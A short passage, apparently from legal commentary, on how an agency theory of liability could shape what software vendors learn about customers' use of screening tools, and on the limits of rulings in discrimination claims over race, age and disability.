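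Under the agency theory, vendors may have to answer for what their customers do with a tool, which gives them a reason to find out. The theory could also give them a reason to know less, if ignorance makes them look less like agents. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The claims concern race, age and disability, so even a full trial may reveal little about how the software treats women.
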